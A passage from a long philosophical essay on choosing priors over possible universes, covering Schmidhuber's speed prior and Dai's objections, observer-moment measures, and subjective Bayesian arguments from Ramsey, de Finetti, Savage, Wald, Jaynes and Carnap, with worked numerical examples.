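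The speed prior, which he published separately as *The Speed Prior* (2002), gives each phase half the weight of the previous one:

S(*x*) = sum over phases *i* of 2^(−*i*) × S_*i*(*x*),

where S_*i*(*x*) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x* in phase *i*. A program that finishes early contributes in that phase and in every later one, so it collects more weight than a program of the same length that finishes late.

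Suppose there are just two programs, each 3 bits long. The fast one prints its universe's history in 4 steps, while the slow one takes 1,024. In phase *i*, each gets 2^(*i* − 3) steps.

| | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| First phase in which it finishes | 5 | 13 |
| Contribution to the universal prior | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Contribution to the speed prior | 1/128 | 1/32,768 |

The fast program contributes 1/8 × (1/32 + 1/64 + ...) = 1/8 × 1/16. The slow program takes 256 times as many steps, and its universe gets 1/256 of the weight.

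Schmidhuber based the halving on the postulate that the total prior weight of everything FAST cannot compute within time *t* should be inversely proportional to *t*. He defended it by imagining a "Great Programmer" who runs the universes, perhaps as a by-product of searching for something else. An observer in one of them knows that the programmer had enough resources to compute her, but she doesn't know how long the run will last. Schmidhuber thought it reasonable for her to assume that the more resources a computation needs, the less likely programmers are to run it. In a Serious Science lecture, *Speed Prior*, he supported this by comparison with a person's own computer, where most of the data took microseconds to compute and very little took days.

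This is a reason to give less weight to universes that take longer to compute, but not a reason to choose 1/*t* in particular. A programmer who avoids long computations could equally well follow 1/*t*² or 1/√*t*. The comparison with computer files is also weak support, because it describes computers that people built in this universe for their own purposes. Nobody knows whether whatever runs the universes, if anything does, has similar limits on its computing resources.

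In January 2002 Dai told Finney that Schmidhuber thought the choice of prior was a matter of logical necessity, and he invited Schmidhuber to correct him. Only one part of the paper fits that description. Schmidhuber gave zero weight to any universe that would take uncountably many steps to compute (more than an infinite list could contain), because he thought such computations make no sense. He chose among the remaining priors by plausibility. He called the speed prior "arguably the most plausible and natural one", explained what he would do if he were the Great Programmer, and made predictions that experiments might contradict. His view is more accurately described as a conjecture about how our universe came about.

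### The cost of random bits

Dai had found something odd in the speed prior soon after reading the paper in December 2000. Each extra bit in a program divides its weight by four. The bit halves the weight once, as under the universal prior. It also halves the number of steps the program gets in each phase, so the program finishes one phase later, which halves its weight again. A string of *n* random bits has no program much shorter than itself, so it gets a weight of about 2^(−*n*) under the other priors but only about 2^(−2*n*) under the speed prior.

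Schmidhuber replied that every prior in his paper gives vanishing weight to a truly random universe. The apparent randomness in ours must then come from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but isn't. The speed prior adds only that the generator is fast.

Dai thought this overlooked how many random universes there are. He compared two programs that contain the laws of our universe. One reads the outcome of each random event directly from its input tape, while the other treats the rest of the tape as a pseudorandom generator and runs it. The first should be a little shorter, since it doesn't have to run a generator.

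Suppose a history contains 100 random events and a generator takes 20 bits to write down. There are 2^100 truly random histories. Under the universal prior, each has a weight of 2^(−100) relative to the program with the laws, so together they keep all of that program's weight. Under the speed prior, each gets 2^(−200), so together they keep only 2^(−100). A single history from a 20-bit generator keeps 2^(−40) under the speed prior, which is about 10^18 times as much. This ignores the small differences in length and running time between the two programs. The speed prior therefore makes it almost certain that the apparent randomness comes from a generator, whereas the universal prior gives more weight to truly random universes. Dai found the speed prior's result hard to believe because it would in principle allow somebody to compute the entire history of the universe from the information in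 a single tea leaf.

The extra factor comes from the way FAST divides up its steps, not from the slowness of these universes, since a program that copies *n* random bits from its tape needs only about *n* steps. Giving each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/*t*, where *t* is its running time, would avoid the extra factor. This would still favour fast universes, but each bit would reduce the weight by only a factor of two. Dai's objection is therefore good against Schmidhuber's formula, but much weaker against the general idea that slow universes count for less.

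Later work suggests that a speed prior can cope with randomness. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) proposed a variant and proved that it can predict sequences drawn from any probability distribution that an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Fair coin tosses are an easy case. The variant is computable, unlike the universal prior, but the general method takes doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^*n*) steps. Filan and colleagues proved better limits on the computing time of Schmidhuber's own prior for sequences that are computable in polynomial time.

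These theorems concern how well an agent would predict if it used such a prior, and do not bear on whether our universe came from one. But they do remove one objection to the view that agents should match a real measure, namely that nobody can match a number that no procedure can compute.

### Predictions and quantum computers

If the weighting is a fact, it should have consequences that people can look for. Schmidhuber predicted that the timing of neutron decays and the results of measurements on widely separated entangled particles follow hidden patterns produced by a short and fast generator. He thought the lack of evidence for such patterns might only mean that nobody had searched systematically. But he acknowledged that there is no known limit on how long the search might take, so a failure to find the patterns would never quite refute him.

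He also predicted that the universe is unlikely to last many times longer than it has so far. The probability that it lasts 2^*n* times its present age is at most 2^(−*n*), provided that its later moments take at least as much computation as its early ones. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so the chance that it reaches 14 trillion years, roughly ten doublings, would be at most one in a thousand. He accepted that nobody could verify this prediction.

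Quantum computers are a better test. In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber said that large universal quantum computers, the kind that could break cryptographic codes, would not work well because they would need too many computational resources in interfering parallel universes. He thought that machines for simulating quantum systems might work, and so might adiabatic machines, which change gradually until they settle into a state that encodes the answer.

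The exception for simulators is hard to reconcile with the reason. If an ordinary computer needs an enormous number of steps to simulate a quantum system, the system should take the Great Programmer a lot of computation whether or not somebody built it to break codes. An ordinary piece of metal contains far more interacting particles than any quantum computer. Anyone who accepts the speed prior must already suppose that such matter follows some process that takes less computation and only looks like full quantum mechanics.

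The speed prior predicts little about small quantum computers. The usual way of simulating *n* qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, takes roughly 2^*n* steps. If, for illustration, computing everything else in our universe's history takes 2^400 steps, a 50-qubit machine would add about 2^50, which makes no noticeable difference to the total or to the universe's weight. A 500-qubit machine would multiply the total by about 2^100 and divide the weight by the same amount. So neither the success nor the repeated failure of small machines would be evidence for or against the prior. The relevant result would be a large machine reliably doing something that can't be simulated with a shortcut.

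Even then, a determined believer in the speed prior could say that she had hallucinated the result, as Dai described, but this becomes harder to maintain as more people check it. If each check has an independent chance of one in a thousand of going wrong in this way, ten of them roughly offset a penalty of 2^100. She could also conclude that quantum computers never took much computation to simulate, since nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do it quickly. The title *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* refers to this possibility. BQP is the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently, and BPP is the class that ordinary computers can solve efficiently if they are allowed to toss coins.

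Or she could suppose that the Great Programmer has a quantum computer. Universes with working quantum computers would then no longer be slow to run, so she would keep the idea of a speed prior but give up the prediction. Dai gave this example in November 1998, in a message that Jacques Mallah quoted, when he warned that probabilities based on how quickly programs run depend heavily on the kind of computer.

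Finney proposes building a small machine to see which prior is true, which assumes an agent who is unsure which prior is right. Suppose she gives the speed prior and the universal prior a probability of one half each, and that a sufficiently large machine would work with probability 0.9 under the universal prior and practically never under the speed prior. If the machine fails, her probability for the speed prior rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If it works, that probability falls close to zero. This is ordinary learning, and it seems sensible for anyone who thinks there is a fact to discover. But her actual weighting is the mixture of the two priors, and the one half is another starting number, which she needed before the test. Someone already certain of the speed prior couldn't learn in this way.

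To someone who holds Dai's view, the same experiment only shows which universes she can still affect. The result doesn't confirm or refute her weighting, because the weighting isn't a claim about which universes exist. She therefore can't be wrong about the measure, but she also can't count a successful prediction in favour of her weights, as Schmidhuber could if large quantum computers kept failing for no known reason.

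### From universes to observers

A measure over universes isn't enough to determine what an individual should expect, because a universe may contain many observers or none. Finney and Dai addressed this by applying the universal prior to observers as well. They worked with observer-moments, each of which is one person's experience over a time too short for the experience to change.

Giving every observer-moment the full measure of each universe that contains it doesn't work. A very short program prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and eventually prints a number that encodes the state of any given brain. Since the program is so short, everyone would have to conclude that they probably live inside a counting program.

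Dai therefore added a second program, which takes the output of the first and picks out the observer-moment. If the universe's program has *n* bits and the locating program has *m*, together they contribute 2^(−(*n* + *m*)) to the observer-moment's measure. Finney estimated that fewer than 1,000 bits are enough to find a particular brain state in a non-branching universe the size of the visible one. To find the same state in the output of the counting program, the locating program would have to contain the state's whole description, which he put at gigabytes at least, so the counting program contributes practically nothing. The method also deals with the suggestion that atoms vibrating in a crystal encode every possible experience, because the locating program would again have to contain a description of the experience.

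Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, drew eight predictions from this theory, including that a relatively simple program should be able to express the laws of physics, that the universe should not be much bigger than humans need, and that there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the future than are alive today. We should also be surprised to find ourselves as tiny, very fast minds, because larger and slower minds are easier to locate. Finney therefore suggested that moving one's mind to a tiny, fast computer could be like accepting a large risk of death.

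Paddy Leahy, another contributor to the list, had already argued, in a message that Finney quoted in May 2005, that people can get whatever answer they like by picking the right measure. He suspected that if our universe were obviously complex, people would be publishing arguments for "natural" measures that favour complexity. Simple laws of physics are poor evidence against Leahy, since people knew about those laws before they chose the measure. The predictions about aliens and future people would be better evidence, if anyone could check them.

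Finney acknowledged that the prior is uncomputable, depends on the choice of universal machine, and gives zero probability to a universe containing a halting oracle, however unsure we are that such oracles are impossible. Quantum branching worried him most. If every outcome of every quantum event happens, as in Everett's interpretation, the locating program has to specify one branch out of an astronomical number, and the observer's measure drops to almost nothing. Finney considered whether most branches contain the same people, but found it more attractive to conclude that Everett was wrong. However, a universe with a single random history needs just as many bits to specify its outcomes, which led him to Schmidhuber's conclusion that the randomness is fake.

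That last step seems too quick. Dai's argument about random strings also applies here. Each random history has a long program, but there are so many of these histories that together they lose no weight. An observer who asks what kind of universe she is in has to add up their weights. She may then find that her exact experiences have a tiny measure under every hypothesis, in which case that tiny measure is no reason to prefer one to another.

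Paul Christiano, who later took up the theory, applied it to a problem about counting minds. A computer two atoms thick runs a conscious simulation, and somebody splits it lengthwise into two computers, each one atom thick. If the number of minds doubles, it is hard to say when during the split this happens. Christiano argued that nothing of moral importance changes, because each layer already had its own description of the same complexity before the split. A drawback of this view is that a simulated person should pay to run on thicker wires, although she would never notice the difference.

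The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought the universal prior might be a good general guide to prediction, but he doubted that it helps people work out who or where they are, partly because nobody knows which program for locating an observer is shortest. Christiano's answer depends on that program picking out layers of atoms. If it picks out whole computers instead, the thickness of their wires stops mattering, and there is no agreed way to find out which of the two the shortest program picks out.

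Carlsmith also objected to the weights people get when the shortest program *is* known. Suppose a million identical people wake up in identical numbered rooms, and the locating program finds each person by room number, written in binary. On the version of the prior he used, each extra digit divides the weight by three. The number 1 has one digit and the number 10 has four (1010), so someone who wakes up in one of these rooms should think she is 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. He granted that unequal weights have the advantage of still adding up to one if there are infinitely many rooms, but he could not see what a room's number has to do with who anyone is likely to be.

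He illustrated this with a bet. If there are only two people, in rooms 1 and 2, each should think she is three times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 2. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 is then worth 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5 to each of them, so both accept, and together they lose $40 every time. A defender of the measure can say that the winner has three times as much of it. But the loser has the same evidence and reasons in the same way, and differs only in the length of her room number.

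Carlsmith considered saying instead that we *care* more about the person in room 1. This removes the strange claim about which person one is likely to be, but he thought it looked like prejudice, because the person in room 10 suffers just as much if she loses an arm.

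## The view that coherence is all that can be asked of a prior

A subjective Bayesian would let the people in Carlsmith's numbered rooms start from any coherent degrees of belief, whether they think all the rooms equally likely or favour the low numbers. Subjective Bayesians agree with Dai that the starting weights need not match any fact, but they consider these weights beliefs.

### Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage

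*Truth and Probability*, written in 1926 by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, grew out of his criticisms of the economist John Maynard Keynes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. Keynes thought that probability was a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, which people could perceive much as they see that one statement follows from another. Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive this relation and suspected that nobody else could either.

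Ramsey took probability to be a degree of belief and proposed to measure it by what people do. In one example, a walker at a crossroads thinks he knows the way but could cross a field to ask somebody. The less sure he is, the further he will go to ask. Suppose that reaching the right place is worth 10 more to him than reaching the wrong one, and that he would accept a detour with a disadvantage of up to 2. He must then give himself a 0.2 chance of being wrong, since 0.2 × 10 = 2, so his degree of belief that he is on the right road is 0.8.

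Ramsey did not think that logic could determine a person's initial degrees of belief. Someone about to draw a ball from an urn may expect white or black as strongly as he likes, as long as his expectations are consistent. Logic requires only that if he has some expectations, he also has certain others. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological interpretation of degrees of belief and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

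Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who reached similar ideas independently, set them out in *Foresight* in 1937. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *Coherence* that de Finetti identified a person's probability for an event with the value she puts on a contract that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. De Finetti later said that probability does not exist, meaning outside people's opinions. He therefore saw no sense in asking whether a coherent opinion about tomorrow's rain is the correct one, since there is no fact beyond whether it rains for the probability to match.

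The statistician Leonard Savage built the most complete version of the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that he preferred the word "personalistic" to "subjective". It motivates the approach by observing that people bet on single events, such as a particular election, so they must have probabilities that are not long-run frequencies. These probabilities may differ between people with different beliefs and temperaments. Savage likewise accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence could disagree.

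De Finetti's argument for requiring only coherence would fail if Schmidhuber were right that universes have a real measure, because an agent's weights could then be correct or incorrect. Ramsey's and Savage's arguments could survive, since reason alone might not require anyone to start from that measure.

### A sure loss

Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it won't. By de Finetti's definition, she will pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains and another 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, so a bookmaker can sell her both.

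| | It rains | It doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two bets | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Payment from the bet on rain | 1.00 | 0 |
| Payment from the bet on no rain | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

She loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her degrees of belief were 0.4 and 0.4 instead, the bookmaker would buy both bets from her for 0.80 and collect 1. She is safe only if the two numbers add up to one. De Finetti showed that anyone whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms is open to some Dutch book, and that no finite set of bets is a Dutch book against someone who obeys them. But degrees of belief of 0.99 and 0.01 are as safe as 0.5 and 0.5.

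An obvious objection is that the woman in the example could decline to bet. Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, a post on LessWrong, objects that belief is not literally the same thing as willingness to bet, and that problems in a hypothetical game are no practical reason to change what one does outside it. He agrees with the many philosophers who think that the Dutch book only illustrates an inconsistency that is already there. Together, the two bets guarantee a payment of 1, yet she is willing to pay 1.20 for them, so she values the same thing differently depending on its description.

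The argument works differently if the weights express caring, as Dai proposed. Suppose someone gives slow and fast universes a caring weight of 0.6 each. If she buys a bet that pays 1 in slow universes, she pays its price *c* in both kinds, so the bet's value to her is 0.6 − 1.2*c*. She will pay at most 0.5 for this bet or the opposite one, so the bookmaker makes no profit. Only the ratio of her caring weights affects what she does, so she can always rescale them to add up to one.

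### Savage's theorem

Savage wanted to derive probabilities from preferences without assuming that people already have them, or that money measures what they value. He described an act by what it leads to in each possible state of the world, and asked what a reasonable person's preferences among acts would be like. His main axioms, in words, are these:

- The person can compare any two acts, and her preferences don't go round in circles.
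- If two acts have the same result in some states, her preference between them doesn't depend on what that shared result is. (This is the sure-thing principle.)
- Her ranking of prizes is the same in every state.
- If she would rather win a prize on rain than on snow, this stays true when the prize changes to any other worth having.
- She isn't indifferent between everything.
- She can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's result in any one of them would not reverse a definite preference.

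A further technical axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible results. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability function. Her utility function is also fixed, except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale. The probability function is unique only if a prize is worth the same to her in every state, that is, if her utility is state-independent.

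The last axiom in the list turns preferences into exact probabilities. The buyer of the bank-key machine might consider a lottery of 1,000 tickets, each of which she thinks is equally likely to win. If she is indifferent between getting a prize if the quantum computer works and getting the same prize if one of the first 750 tickets wins, her probability that the computer works is 0.75. At that probability, the two machines are equally good buys for her.

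Another buyer might trade the same prize for only 10 tickets. Both buyers can satisfy every axiom, and Savage's theorem then gives the first a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.01. The theorem recovers a person's prior from her preferences, so someone who doesn't yet know which machine to prefer can't use it to find out. Savage saw the axioms mainly as a way for people to check their own decisions for consistency.

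Many people's preferences don't fit any probability function. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse. These people seem to prefer known chances to unknown ones, and the weight of the slow universes is almost completely unknown.

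In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Glenn Shafer argues that Savage's case for his axioms relies heavily on empirical assumptions that experiments have refuted. He therefore rejects the usual defense, that the axioms describe how people should choose and so it doesn't matter that people often choose otherwise. His doubts are especially relevant to universes, because the theorem requires a complete set of preferences and few people have settled preferences about bets between slow and fast universes.

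### Wald's result

Demski prefers an argument that doesn't involve a bookmaker. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved complete class theorems, which concern strategies that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. It is hard to see why anyone would knowingly stick with a dominated strategy, since switching to the one that dominates it wouldn't leave them worse off in any world.

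Demski's numerical example has two possible worlds and three acts.

| Strategy | Utility in world 1 | Utility in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 10 |
| Z | 10 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin between Y and Z | 5.5 on average | 5.5 on average |

Neither Y nor Z dominates X, because each does worse than X in one of the worlds. Yet no prior makes X the best act. If world 1 has probability *p*, Y is worth 10 − 9*p* and Z is worth 1 + 9*p*, so at least one of them is always worth 5.5 or more. No prior can favor X because the coin toss is better than X in both worlds.

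Wald's result generalises the example. If there are finitely many worlds and acts, and the agent can randomise between acts, then every undominated strategy is best under some prior. With two worlds, each strategy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in world 1 and world 2. Random mixtures fill in the straight lines between the points, which gives a shape with no dents. An undominated strategy lies on the upper right edge, where one can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights of the two worlds in a prior that makes the strategy best.

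Act Y is best under any prior that gives world 1 a probability of one half or less, and Z is best under any prior that gives it one half or more. An agent that always chooses Y is therefore undominated, and so is one that always chooses Z. The same is true of the two machines for cracking the bank key. Wald's argument rules out building neither machine, because the classical computer makes a profit in every world, but it doesn't determine which machine to build. Demski says only that the theorem supports "some" prior, and that further considerations push realistic agents towards spreading their weight widely.

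He also points out that the proof never assumes that the agent is uncertain. It needs only a separate ranking of acts for each world, and the worlds could be people instead. The theorem then becomes one about groups, in which any undominated collective decision is made as if each member's utility had some weight. A commenter who had worked on merging two agents with utilities U and V into one that maximises *a*U + *b*V said that the theory "sheds no light on choosing a and b". So the argument supports having weights, whether they express belief or caring, but doesn't help in choosing them.

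Another commenter raised the more basic doubt that, although any undominated choice can be described as maximising a weighted sum, this may be a rationalisation after the fact rather than how anybody made the choice. Someone who chooses Y out of habit has no weights in mind. Demski broadly agreed. The same commenter found a gap in Demski's original version of the theorem, which was supposed to guarantee a prior that gives every world some weight. Suppose a forecaster must state the probability that a coin will land heads, and loses the square of her error. Always saying 0 is undominated, because nothing else does as well if the coin lands tails. But only someone who was certain of tails would say it. So a strategy can pass Wald's test even if the only prior that supports it gives a real possibility no weight.

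### Why the justification has to stop

The arguments so far show why a person should have a coherent prior. The best argument against asking her to justify it is that she could never finish doing so.

Suppose someone asks a doctor why she starts from a probability of 1 in 100 that her patient has a certain disease. She cites a survey in which 1 person in 100 had it. The survey supports that figure only if the people in it were enough like her patient, so she also needs a degree of belief that they were. If she keeps answering with evidence, the questions go on forever. If she stops at a rule, such as treating all possibilities as equally likely, someone can ask her to justify the rule.

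David Hume found the same difficulty in the eighteenth century. Past experience supports a prediction only if the future will resemble the past, and defending that assumption by saying it has worked so far assumes it again. Michael Huemer puts the problem in terms of probability in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*. He argues that every empirical inference depends on background probabilities, and that neither observation, logic nor the analysis of concepts can justify all of them.

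But Huemer presents this as an argument against empiricism, and it does not establish the subjective view by itself. Someone who accepts it could become a sceptic, or could hold that reason makes some starting weights evident without further argument. Subjectivists need the extra premise that people may rationally begin from opinions they cannot defend. Ramsey came close to saying this. He accepted that nobody can prove to a man without the habit of induction that he is wrong, but saw nothing peculiar in this, because nobody can prove to a man who doubts his memory that it is reliable either.

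The regress also applies to coherence, since Savage's axioms are rules too and one can ask what justifies them. Subjectivists can answer that an incoherent person fails by her own standards, since she pays 1.20 for what she values at 1, whereas a person with a strange prior need not fail by any standard she accepts. This is a good reason to treat coherence differently from other rules. But it doesn't follow that coherence is the only requirement, because people can be unreasonable in ways they don't mind.

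### Expecting the opposite of what one has seen

Most critics object that coherence allows absurd priors. The table shows three people who each start with a probability of one half that the first raven they see will be black, and then see a hundred ravens, all black.

| Starting opinion | Probability that the next raven is black |
|---|---|
| Every proportion of black ravens is equally likely | 101/102, or about 0.99 |
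| Each raven is like a separate toss of a fair coin | 0.5 |
| Each raven has a 0.9 chance of differing in colour from the one before | 0.1 |

All three obey the probability axioms and Bayes' rule, and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any of them. But one has learned what most people would learn, another has learned nothing, and the third expects a white raven. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti, who say that de Finetti's slogan encourages the suspicion that "anything goes" on the subjective view. They found physicists and forensic scientists especially likely to share this suspicion.

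One reply to the charge that anyone may believe what suits them is that people don't choose their priors. A subjectivist asks a person to report what she actually believes, and hardly anyone believes that ravens alternate. The reply is fair, but it is less useful for universes, because many people have no opinion about them until somebody asks. It also doesn't address the few people who really do have strange priors.

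De Finetti's own work gives a more substantial answer. A person's degrees of belief about a series of observations are exchangeable if the probability she gives to a set of results doesn't depend on their order. The person who expects ravens to alternate doesn't have exchangeable beliefs, since she gives black-black-white a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 and black-white-black a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. De Finetti proved that someone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series reasons as if each observation were an independent chance event, even if she doesn't believe in objective chances. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, she must be confident that, after she has seen enough ravens, her probability that the next one is black will be close to the true proportion of black ravens.

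But exchangeability isn't enough. The person who treats ravens as tosses of a fair coin also has exchangeable beliefs. She is confident that her probability will match the true proportion only because she was already sure that half of all ravens are black. To learn, she would have to start with some doubt about that, which coherence doesn't require. With enough open-mindedness of this kind, people whose beliefs start far apart will often converge as evidence comes in.

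Coherence also doesn't require anyone to have exchangeable beliefs, or determine which descriptions those beliefs should apply to. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with invented colour words. Suppose a raven is "blite" if it is black and first observed before 2050, or if it is white and not observed before 2050. Every black raven seen so far is blite. Someone whose beliefs are exchangeable and open-minded about blite ravens will expect ravens first seen from 2050 onwards to be blite too, and therefore white. She is as coherent as someone who expects them to be black.

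Ramsey answered that it is reasonable to trust induction because the world is such that inductive arguments mostly lead to true opinions. By that standard, the person who expects ravens to alternate has a bad habit of mind, however consistent she is. But Ramsey is judging a prior by how well it fits the world, which requires more than coherence. If many universes are real, his standard is also harder to apply, because induction works in some of them and fails in others, and one has to weigh the universes before saying that it mostly works.

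A subjectivist who requires only coherence can still criticise strange priors from the standpoint of her own. After the hundred black ravens, the person who expects alternation will pay up to 0.90 for a bet that pays 1 if the next raven is white. Someone who started with every proportion equally likely values that bet at about 0.01 and will happily sell it. She can call the purchase foolish because she expects the buyer to lose, though the buyer is equally consistent in expecting to win. Her position is much like Garrabrant's towards the man who cares about worlds with a teapot in orbit, except that the two bettors disagree about what will happen rather than about what matters.

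A doctor could have a coherent prior on which a long run of accurate test results makes the next one likely to be wrong. A patient with ordinary expectations would have good reason to find another doctor. But to show that the doctor is irrational, and not just that he disagrees with her, the patient needs a standard other than coherence.

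## The view that reason narrows the choice of prior

The patient can appeal to one further standard that most Bayesians accept. If someone knows the objective chance of an event, and knows nothing else that bears on it, her degree of belief in the event should equal that chance. Suppose the doctor knows that each test result has a 95% chance of being right, whatever the earlier results were. Then it is irrational for her to expect an error after a long run of accurate results, even if her prior is coherent. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, counts this rule as a strong reason to reject the view that any coherent prior is acceptable.

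The rule doesn't help if the doctor has no idea how reliable the test is. It helps even less with universes, because nobody knows of a chance process that produces them. Anyone who thinks reason settles such cases has to say what weights a person should start from when she knows almost nothing.

### Equal weights

The oldest answer is the principle of indifference, which requires us to give equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour one over another. If someone knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors, she should give each door a probability of one third. The principle seems fair, because a prior that favours one hypothesis before any evidence looks prejudiced.

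The philosopher Bas van Fraassen challenged the principle of indifference with an imaginary factory that produces cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. He asked how probable it is that the next cube has sides of 1 cm or less if we know nothing else about the factory.

| Quantity with evenly spread weight | Full range | Range for sides up to 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
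| Face area | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The cubes are the same in every row. Schwarz writes in *Simplicity and indifference* that the tricky part of the principle is explaining which possibilities are similar enough to deserve equal weights. Meacham argues that the principle's defenders have only three options. If they require equal weights under every description, they contradict themselves, because the same cube would have to be small with probability 1/2 and also with probability 1/8. If they allow any description, the principle rules out almost nothing. If they insist on one description, such as side length, they need a reason for choosing it, and there doesn't seem to be one.

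In 2010 the philosopher Roger White replied that people misdescribe the example. If we divide the face areas into four equal ranges, the cubes with sides up to 1 cm are exactly those in the lowest range, and the larger cubes fill the other three. Suppose we have no more reason to expect small sides than large ones, and no more reason to expect one range of areas than another. Then we have no more reason to expect an area between 1 and 4 cm² than one between 1 and 2 cm². That is absurd, because the first range includes all of the second and more. So our reasons cannot be evenly balanced in both respects.

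White's argument is valid, but it doesn't show which of the two judgments to give up. As Meacham points out, White never explains when somebody has no more reason to expect one thing than another, so his version of the principle doesn't supply a prior.

The same problem affects the buyer in the bank key example. If she lists two possibilities, slow universes and fast ones, the principle gives the slow ones a weight of 1/2, so she builds the classical computer. If she lists four kinds of slow universe and one kind of fast universe, the slow ones get 4/5, which is above the threshold of 3/4, so she builds the quantum computer.

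No prior can give equal weight to every universe on an infinite list, such as one universe for each program. As Dai pointed out, equal weights would add up to either infinity or zero, not one.

The claim that weights of zero add up to zero relies on an axiom called countable additivity, which applies the ordinary addition rule to infinite lists. De Finetti rejected the axiom, and without it every universe can have a weight of zero while the whole list has a weight of one. But dropping the axiom has strange results. Suppose somebody draws two whole numbers independently, with every number having a weight of zero, and shows one of them to a friend. Only finitely many numbers are smaller than the one she sees, so she will be certain that the hidden number is larger. If she had been shown the other number instead, she would have been just as certain that this one was larger.

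Anyone who keeps the axiom must therefore favour some universes over others. This is one reason Dai complains in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* that no prior can express complete ignorance.

### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes extended the principle of indifference to people who know something about the possibilities but not enough to fix their probabilities. He used entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

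entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p* over the possibilities).

Jaynes's rule is to list the possible outcomes, write down what one knows as constraints on their probabilities, and choose the highest-entropy probabilities that satisfy the constraints. With natural logarithms, two outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33.

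Jaynes illustrated this with a die whose average roll is 4.5, where a fair die averages 3.5. Many sets of probabilities give an average of 4.5. The one with the highest entropy gives a probability of about 0.05 to a one and 0.35 to a six, with each number about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower number. He thought that anyone who chose a less even set would be assuming something she didn't know. Without the information about the average, the rule gives each face 1/6, as the principle of indifference does.

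It also has the problem of the cubes, because the most even distribution over side lengths is not the most even distribution over volumes. Jaynes addressed this by looking for symmetries in the problem. If someone has no idea of the scale of what she is measuring, her prior shouldn't change when she changes her units, so she spreads the weight evenly over the *logarithm* of the length. Suppose the factory's cubes have sides between 0.5 and 2 cm. On a logarithmic scale, 1 cm is halfway between those limits, so the probability of a side of 1 cm or less is 1/2. Face areas run from 0.25 to 4 cm², and 1 cm² is halfway along that scale too, as is 1 cm³ for volumes, so all three descriptions give the same probability.

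But in the original example, the sides can be arbitrarily short. The logarithmic scale then has no lower end, so weight cannot be spread evenly along it, just as it cannot be spread evenly over an infinite list of universes. The remedy also depends on the assumption that ignorance of scale is the right kind of ignorance to start from. Meacham counts a logarithmic scale as one of the infinitely many scales that a defender of indifference would have to choose between.

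Jaynes's rule works very well in physics, where it gives the standard probabilities for the behaviour of gases, and early defenders took this as evidence for the rule. Meacham notes that both supporters and opponents now widely regard that inference as a mistake. The rule's success shows which weights suit the gases in our universe, which people could learn by studying gases. It doesn't follow that anyone who hadn't studied them was rationally required to use those weights.

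Applied to universes, the rule can produce a preference for short programs, even though its only purpose is to spread weight evenly. Suppose each finite string of 0s and 1s is the program for one universe, and we know that the average length of a program, counting each by its weight, is 10 bits. In the distribution with the highest entropy, each extra bit then multiplies a program's weight by 0.45. If the average is longer, this factor is closer to one half, the factor in the universal prior. But nobody knows the average length, and without that constraint there is no highest entropy, because one can always spread the weight more evenly by including more programs.

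### Carnap's continuum

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who spent much of his career on the logic of science, looked for rules that determine how far a given body of evidence supports a prediction. In 1952 he described a whole family of them. Suppose that each observation is of one of *k* kinds, and that *n_i* of the *n* observations so far have been of kind *i*. The probability that the next observation is of kind *i* is then

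(*n_i* + L/*k*) / (*n* + L).

The number L, which Carnap wrote as lambda, determines how slowly a person learns. The formula treats her as if she had made L imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds, before any real ones. The table shows the probability that the next trial succeeds when the only two kinds of result are success and failure.

| L | After 8 successes in 10 trials | After 1 success in 1 trial |
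|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
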